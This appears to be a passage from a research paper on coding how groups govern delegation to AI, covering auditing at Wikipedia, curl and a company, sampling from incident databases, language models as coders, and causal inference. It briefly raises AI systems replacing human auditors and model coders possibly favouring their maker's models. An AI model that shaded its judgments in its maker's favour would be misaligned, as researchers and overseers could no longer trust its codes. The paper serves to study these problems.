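**Accountable auditors on Wikipedia and at curl (4B).** Under the codebook, coders enter "yes" if affected people do the auditing themselves. The members of Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group are editors, and bots affect editors, so the code is "present". But the same reasoning would have led to "present" in 2007, when editors complained that the group selected its own members. The Signpost's *BAG, CU nominations* (2008) reports that one editor tried to have the group's page deleted, calling it a self-enforcing bureaucracy. The group then tried letting any qualified person join, but ended the trial in February 2008 after a member who had joined that way hastily approved a bot. Candidates now have to announce their nominations on several community pages, as Wikipedia's *Bot Approvals Group* explains.

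At curl, a coder who thinks first of the maintainers will enter "present", because the maintainers check the reports that take up their own time. A coder who thinks of the reporters, or of the people who rely on curl, will enter "absent", because neither group can choose or remove the team. Both coders would be following the codebook, so it should require a separate answer for each affected group and count "affected people do the auditing" only for the group the auditors belong to.

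**Cost-sharing at the company (2B).** He et al. write that the burden of adopting AI fell on code review. One coder would mark cost-sharing "absent", since the developers who opened pull requests gained and the reviewers did the extra work. But developers at the company do both jobs. Output per active developer rose to about 2.1 times its earlier level, and the load per reviewer to about 2.0 times. If everyone wrote and reviewed in the same proportion, each person's extra reviewing would cover their own extra output.

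A second coder would therefore ask whether the people who write the most also review the most. The study doesn't report this, although it mentions a few people who review a great deal, so the code "not reported" would be at least as defensible as "absent". Counting the pull requests each person wrote and reviewed in the company's logs could settle the question.

**AI reviewers as auditors at the company (4A).** Coders must decide whether anyone audits what the AI systems do. One coder would enter "present" because AI reviewers looked at 84 per cent of pull requests and people looked at 68 per cent. Another would argue that an AI system is not "anyone", and that checking a change before it is merged should be coded under the share of cases reviewed. That coder would find nothing in the study about people re-examining changes after the merge, and would enter "not reported".

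The codebook excludes checks by another AI system from the share of cases reviewed, but doesn't clearly give them a place elsewhere. It should split 4A into two questions, one on who does the checking (people, AI systems or both) and one on whether they do it before or after the output takes effect. Otherwise, a company that replaced all its human auditors with AI systems could keep the same code.

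### Indicators that depend on the rules

Under the proposed definition, coders must be able to record an outcome without knowing the group's rules. The most obvious indicator at curl, the share of reports that the team confirms, fails this test because it depends on what the team counts as a vulnerability. In November 2026 the team judged 45 supposed vulnerabilities from an AI scanner that Anthropic runs. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed 5, considered 36 to be ordinary bugs and 3 not to be bugs, and found 1 completely wrong. But the team had recently started to raise its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so it might have confirmed more of the 45 a year earlier.

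(The scanner is also a separate arrangement, because curl's own maintainers signed up for it. They hope to gain from its findings and they do the checking, so principle 2B is present.)

The company's merge rate has the same weakness. It fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, although the unmerged share rose from 9 to 15 per cent. Even a steady merge rate is weak evidence about quality if reviewers have become more lenient. Reverts, in which developers undo a merged change, are more informative. Their share of all pull requests declined slightly, but somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change. He and colleagues see evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but do not rule out slower damage.

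Measures of the reviewers' workload are more informative. At the company, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a substantive human review used to take at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. At curl, report quality improved in the spring of 2026, but by April reports were arriving at a little over double the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 11 April. In his 5 June email, he wrote that the team was getting more than one a day. A coder who measured only report quality would have recorded a recovery just before the team became so overloaded that it took July off.

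In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg calls that break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. This is good evidence that the break helped the team, but weaker evidence that it was safe for curl's users. On 15 September the team received a report of one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time. If the same report had come on 1 July from someone without a support contract, it would have waited a month.

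The Dutch file has the opposite problem, because one remark could be used as evidence twice. The speaker said that fighting the system was hopeless, which supports coding appeal as "absent" and also suggests a poor outcome for the control people still held. Analysts should count the remark only once.

The Wikipedia file covers nine of the eleven principles but contains no outcome measures. The company's file covers only three but has by far the best outcome data. Only curl's file is strong on both, but nearly all of it comes from Stenberg, who helps make the rules and is one of the people they are meant to protect. Researchers should interview some of the reporters and have outside experts re-examine a sample of the reports before relying on the curl codes.

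## Sampling, coding at scale and causal inference

The four trial cases were chosen for convenience, but three hundred more chosen for being well known or well documented would be a poor guide to which rules work. Companies write up their successes and reporters investigate disasters, so how well known a case is often depends on its outcome. Researchers need a way to choose cases that doesn't depend on the outcome.

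### How a case gets into a database

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and record it. Then the record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. The chances of passing each filter multiply, so if one kind of incident has an 80 per cent chance at each filter and another has a 50 per cent chance, about 26 per cent of the first kind will reach the database, compared with under 2 per cent of the second.

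A chatbot's shocking answer that spreads on social media is likely to be reported. AI use that people conceal at work is unlikely to be, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out. Slow harms also tend to go unreported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on an AI system rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. If a team gradually forgot how to do its own work, that would go unreported for the same reason.

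Even the amount of coverage is hard to interpret. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a single prolific submitter often supplies many of the reports on an incident, and one submitter described stopping when new articles added nothing or when they ran out of time. Coverage also changes over the years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that public interest in AI increases reporting while routine use makes each failure less newsworthy, and that the second effect is probably much stronger.

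A success rate calculated from a collection of failures is misleading. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that nothing stopped the AI system in 972 of them, or 80 per cent. Perez warns that this is partly a result of using a catalogue of things that went wrong. Suppose 1,000 systems start to cause trouble and people stop half of them in time. If reporters hear about 5 per cent of the stopped systems and 20 per cent of the others, the database will contain 25 stops and 100 failures to stop, which gives a failure rate of 80 per cent when the true rate is 50 per cent.

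### Three ways to draw a sample

A researcher could draw 200 entries at random from a government's list of AI systems. Every listed system would have the same chance of selection, however it turned out, so she could estimate the share of listed systems that had been audited to within about 7 percentage points. But she would learn nothing about the systems that officials left off the list, and she would have to ask each office how its system had performed. If the worst-run offices refused most often, the answers would make the listed systems look better than they are.

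Researchers often have no list of cases to sample from. Agrawal and Chhatre (2006) faced this problem in *Explaining Success on the Commons*, a study of village forests in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh. They sampled equally from the low, middle and high hills, and within each band they chose different kinds of institution in proportion to how common they were. The sample wasn't random, but they did not choose forests by their condition. Researchers could sample cases of AI delegation in the same way, using small, medium and large organisations in place of the hill bands.

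**A full count of one platform's communities** includes the failures that nobody would write up. It also helps when a rule is rare. AI rules are so rare on Reddit that a random sample of 300 subreddits would include only about four that have one. With a full count, researchers can instead draw 150 communities that have a rule and 150 that don't.

**Matched pairs.** Lloyd and colleagues suggest comparing similar subreddits that have different rules. Researchers should match the subreddits on size, subject and how much AI content they had before the rule. If the rule made no difference, the subreddit with the rule would do better in about half the pairs. It would do better in 15 or more of 20 pairs only about 2 times in 100. However, researchers can only match on what they have measured, and moderators who write an AI rule may also be more attentive in general.

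| Design | Can it show how common a rule is? | Does it include unnoticed failures? |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from a register | Yes, among listed systems | Yes, if the offices cooperate |
| Full count of a platform | Yes, on that platform | Yes, unless the platform has deleted them |
| Matched pairs | No | Only if the list of candidates does |

For online communities, the best plan is probably to make the full count first and draw the pairs from it. No platform logs all firms or public offices, so researchers would have to start from a register or from a sample like the one in Himachal Pradesh.

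### Language models as coders

A full count can produce far more text than people have time to code. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested whether language models could do this work by comparing 13 models with three people, using the same codebooks and 100 texts for each of 14 text-coding tasks from published political science. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 model set-ups on identifying the main unmet need in each of 150 refugee interviews. Perez had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex code 1,400 AI incidents without seeing each other's answers.

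The scores below are Krippendorff's alpha, except for Perez's, which are Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two coders:

| Task | People with one another | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues, seven more reliable tasks | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 with people |
| Nakamura and colleagues, seven less reliable tasks | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 with people |
| Marston and colleagues, main need | 0.94 | 0.17 to 0.92 with the agreed human answer |
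| Perez, what stopped the AI system | – | 0.46 with each other |
| Perez, whether a stop was feasible | – | 0.32 with each other |

(The first two rows leave out the oldest model, which did worse.)

Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But the three people were the researchers themselves, who coded without training or discussion, and on half the tasks they agreed so little that the models could easily match their level of agreement. A more useful finding is that people and models had trouble with the same texts. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched one person's answer 89 per cent of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66 per cent when they didn't. A clearer codebook for one task raised agreement among the people from about 0.27 to 0.64. It also helped most of the recent models, although two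 small ones did worse with the longer instructions.

In the refugee study, 32 of the 46 set-ups reached 0.80. Settings mattered a good deal. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 0.61 to 0.82 when the researchers switched on its reasoning mode. But the interviews were synthetic, written by another of the tested models. The study also comes from KoboToolbox, whose product includes AI-assisted coding.

Coding AI delegation is probably closer to Perez's task, since coders have to work out from incomplete reports who had the power to do what. Claude and Codex gave the same answer about what stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, but "nothing" was so common an answer that they would have agreed about 63 per cent of the time by chance. Two models can also agree on a wrong answer. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which they had agreed, mostly hard ones, and changed the code in five.

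### Correcting a model with a human-coded sample

If people code a random sample of the cases that a model has coded, researchers can estimate the model's average error and subtract it. Suppose a model codes 1,000 snapshots and finds a working appeal process in 60 per cent. People then code 100 of them, chosen at random. In those 100, the model found an appeal process in 62 and the people found one in 50, so the model's figure is about 12 points too high:

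corrected share = 60% + (50% − 62%) = 48%

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. Nakamura and colleagues use a version of it to estimate how many texts are ambiguous.

How much the model helps depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose the 12-point gap came from 15 snapshots that only the model coded yes and 3 that only the people did. The margin of error on the corrected share is then about 8 points, compared with about 10 points using the 100 human codes alone, so the model's other 900 codes have added very little. If the model and the people had disagreed on only 4 snapshots, the margin would be about 4 points.

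The sample has to be random. Checking the cases on which models disagree is a good way to improve a codebook, but those cases are harder than average, so they would overstate the error rate. For the same reason, Perez's 5 changes in 24 can't be used to estimate the error rate for the whole collection.

Comparisons between successful and failed arrangements can still be biased after researchers correct the overall average. Suppose a model wrongly records an appeal process in 20 per cent of successful arrangements and 5 per cent of failed ones, perhaps because successful groups write better documents. Appeals would then seem to be associated with success even if they made no difference. People should therefore code enough successes and failures for researchers to correct each group separately.

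Human codes aren't always right either. Nakamura and colleagues suggest setting aside the texts that a reasonable person could code either way, then calculating the result twice, first with all of them coded "no" and then with all of them coded "yes". If 43 per cent of snapshots clearly have an appeal process and 10 per cent are doubtful, the share with one is between 43 and 53 per cent. The Arizona team treated its missing values in much the same way.

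Checking the coders' work will not reveal a problem with the codebook. In 632 of Perez's incidents, a stop was possible but absent. In 506 of these, the missing element was legal authority rather than technology, but the coding rules counted harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. Perez acknowledges that the finding depends heavily on this rule.

### When the coder's maker is part of the case

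A language model that codes AI governance will often have to judge the company that made it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, and Anthropic also ranks high. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), which studied sixty models using both human and model coders, raises the question of whether model coders favour models from their own family.

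Researchers can test for this by replacing the names of companies and products with neutral ones, or swapping them, and checking whether the codes change. They can also compare the model's codes with those of human coders separately for cases that involve its maker. Using models from several companies also helps, and *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary judgements, did so to keep a shared bias from inflating agreement. But models from different companies may still share a bias, such as a tendency to accept an AI reviewer as an adequate substitute for a person, which only a comparison with human coders would reveal.

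Comparing a model with human coders is useful only if the humans work independently. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, alpha among the human coders rose from 0.46 to 0.79 after one person ruled on the disagreements, but by the paper's own account the higher score largely measures that person's consistency. Researchers should therefore compare the model's answers with those the coders gave before their disagreements were settled, as well as with the settled ones.

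### Three hundred cases that count as twenty-eight

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. As Perez recounts, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. One of them had been public for only three days, so few groups can have depended on it. If it had been out for a year, thousands of groups might have had to stop work on the same day. A researcher who coded a hundred of those groups couldn't count their stoppages as independent, because they all had the same cause.

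Cases that share a supplier or a model are likely to have other things in common, such as the same faults and default settings. When the groups are of equal size, this formula estimates how many independent cases would give as much information about an average:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of cases and m is the number in each group. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how alike cases in the same group are. It is 0 if sharing a supplier makes no difference and 1 if all of a supplier's cases turn out the same. With 300 cases, three suppliers with 100 cases each, and a correlation of 0.1:

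300 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 300 / 10.9 ≈ 28

Coding more cases from the same suppliers would hardly help. With 3,000 cases, the effective number would still be just under 30. If the 300 cases came from 100 suppliers with three cases each, the effective number would be 250.

This loss mostly affects averages and comparisons between suppliers. If fifty of a supplier's customers audit its system and fifty don't, all hundred have the same faults, so the faults can't explain a difference between the two groups. Researchers should therefore choose cases so that rules vary among each supplier's customers, and match pairs of cases with the same supplier where they can.

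Researchers need to know which model each group uses, but incident data often leave this out. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counts incidents by deployer and finds that six companies, led by Tesla and Facebook, account for about a quarter of them. But this kind of count would treat twenty small firms that all built on one model as twenty unrelated deployers.

### Guards in poor forests, audits in troubled firms

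Agrawal and Chhatre studied 95 community-managed forests. They rated each forest from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) by averaging the views of villagers, a forest department guard and their own investigators. Then they used a regression to separate the effects of 24 variables, including elevation, rainfall and village size. The 15 forests whose communities hired a guard scored 1.22 points lower than otherwise similar forests without one, although Agrawal and Chhatre had expected guards to protect the forests.

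Agrawal and Chhatre attribute this result to villages hiring guards because their forests are already in poor condition, not to guards harming forests. This is plausible, and it could also explain why an earlier study in the Kumaon Himalaya, which Cox and colleagues cite, found the opposite. But Agrawal and Chhatre settled on this explanation after seeing the result, and they say a rigorous test would need data on the same villages over time.

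If reverse causation is possible for guards, it is also possible for the results that came out as expected. Agrawal and Chhatre predicted that older institutions would have better forests because villagers would have had time to fix their rules, and the data showed this association. But villagers may also give up on an institution when their forest disappears. The result for women in leadership is harder to interpret. Agrawal and Chhatre take it as support for women's involvement, but better forests went with higher values on their scale, which runs from 1 for equal representation to 3 for strong male dominance. This is probably because forest decline led to women gaining positions. In three villages in their fieldwork, women gained positions only after the forest had visibly declined.

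Firms may order AI audits for the same reason that villages hire guards. In this invented example, an audit cuts serious errors by 40 per cent wherever a firm introduces one:

| Firms | Number | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubled, start an audit | 30 | 10% | 6% |
| Troubled, no audit | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| Healthy, start an audit | 6 | 2% | 1.2% |
| Healthy, no audit | 54 | 2% | 2% |

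A researcher who saw only the last column would find an average error rate of 5.2 per cent in audited firms and 3.3 per cent in the rest, and might well advise firms to stop using auditors.

Audits also uncover errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. If she counted reported errors, the audited firms would look worse still, so she should have outsiders check a random sample of work from every firm.

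### What dates and single cases add

With dated snapshots, the researcher could also see the third column. The audited firms' average error rate fell from 8.7 to 5.2 per cent, while the others' didn't change. In *Forest commons and local enforcement* (2008), Chhatre and Agrawal similarly looked at how forests in nine countries had changed over five years, rather than at their present condition. They found that stronger local enforcement was associated with a better chance of regrowth.

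Before-and-after comparisons can mislead too. A firm that orders an audit in its worst month would probably have done better the next month anyway. The fairest comparison is with the ten troubled firms that didn't order one. Ideally, it would include several earlier snapshots, to check that both groups had similar trends before the audits.

Staggered rule changes are better still. Suppose a ministry can train auditors for only 20 of its 60 benefits offices at a time, and draws lots to decide the order. The first 20 start in January, and by April their rate of wrong refusals has fallen from 6 to 4 per cent. In the 40 offices still waiting, it has fallen from 6 to 5.5 per cent. The audits therefore account for about 1.5 points of the 2-point fall. In May the next 20 offices start, and the researchers repeat the comparison with the last 20. They shouldn't compare new starters with the offices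 that started in January, whose errors may still be falling because of their own audits.

The lottery matters because the ministry would otherwise be tempted to start with its worst offices. Online communities choose their own dates, so Reddit's AI rules would give researchers many different start dates, but not random ones.

Close study of a few cases can show why a group changed its rules when it did. A firm's minutes might record that managers ordered an audit after a customer complained, that the auditors found a faulty setting, and that someone corrected it the next day. Or they might show that the supplier had fixed the fault a week earlier. At curl, the founder's account suggested that reports improved because of better tools rather than the end of the rewards.

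### Does context defeat comparison?

Some critics think that this kind of comparison removes too much of what makes each case work. In Agrawal and Chhatre's data, for example, forests close to a market were in better condition, although much earlier research had found that roads and markets harm forests. They suggest that in Himachal Pradesh the roads that bring timber buyers also bring officials, who discourage felling. An analyst can therefore misread the distance to a market even when it has been coded correctly.

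Agrawal and Chhatre conclude that there is reason to be pessimistic about finding a universal theory of the commons. Cox and colleagues discuss Oran Young's objection to the design principles, which was that universal principles ought to hold in every case. He preferred to sort problems into types and ask what each type needs.

Cox and colleagues reply that researchers can do both. Tradable permits worked for sulphur dioxide in the United States but may work less well for carbon dioxide, and knowing this makes permits more useful. Agrawal and Chhatre also kept using statistics despite their pessimism. They had learned from fieldwork how women gained power in three villages, but needed the larger sample to find out whether the pattern might extend beyond those villages.

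The reply is convincing only if researchers define the types in advance. If they add a new type each time a principle fails, the principle can never be shown to be wrong. Adding types also leaves fewer cases in each. Split evenly, 300 cases in six types leave 50 per type, and the effective number is smaller if those 50 share a supplier. A first database should therefore use two or three broad types, such as public offices, firms and online communities, and researchers should test any finer distinction on cases they did not use to draw it.
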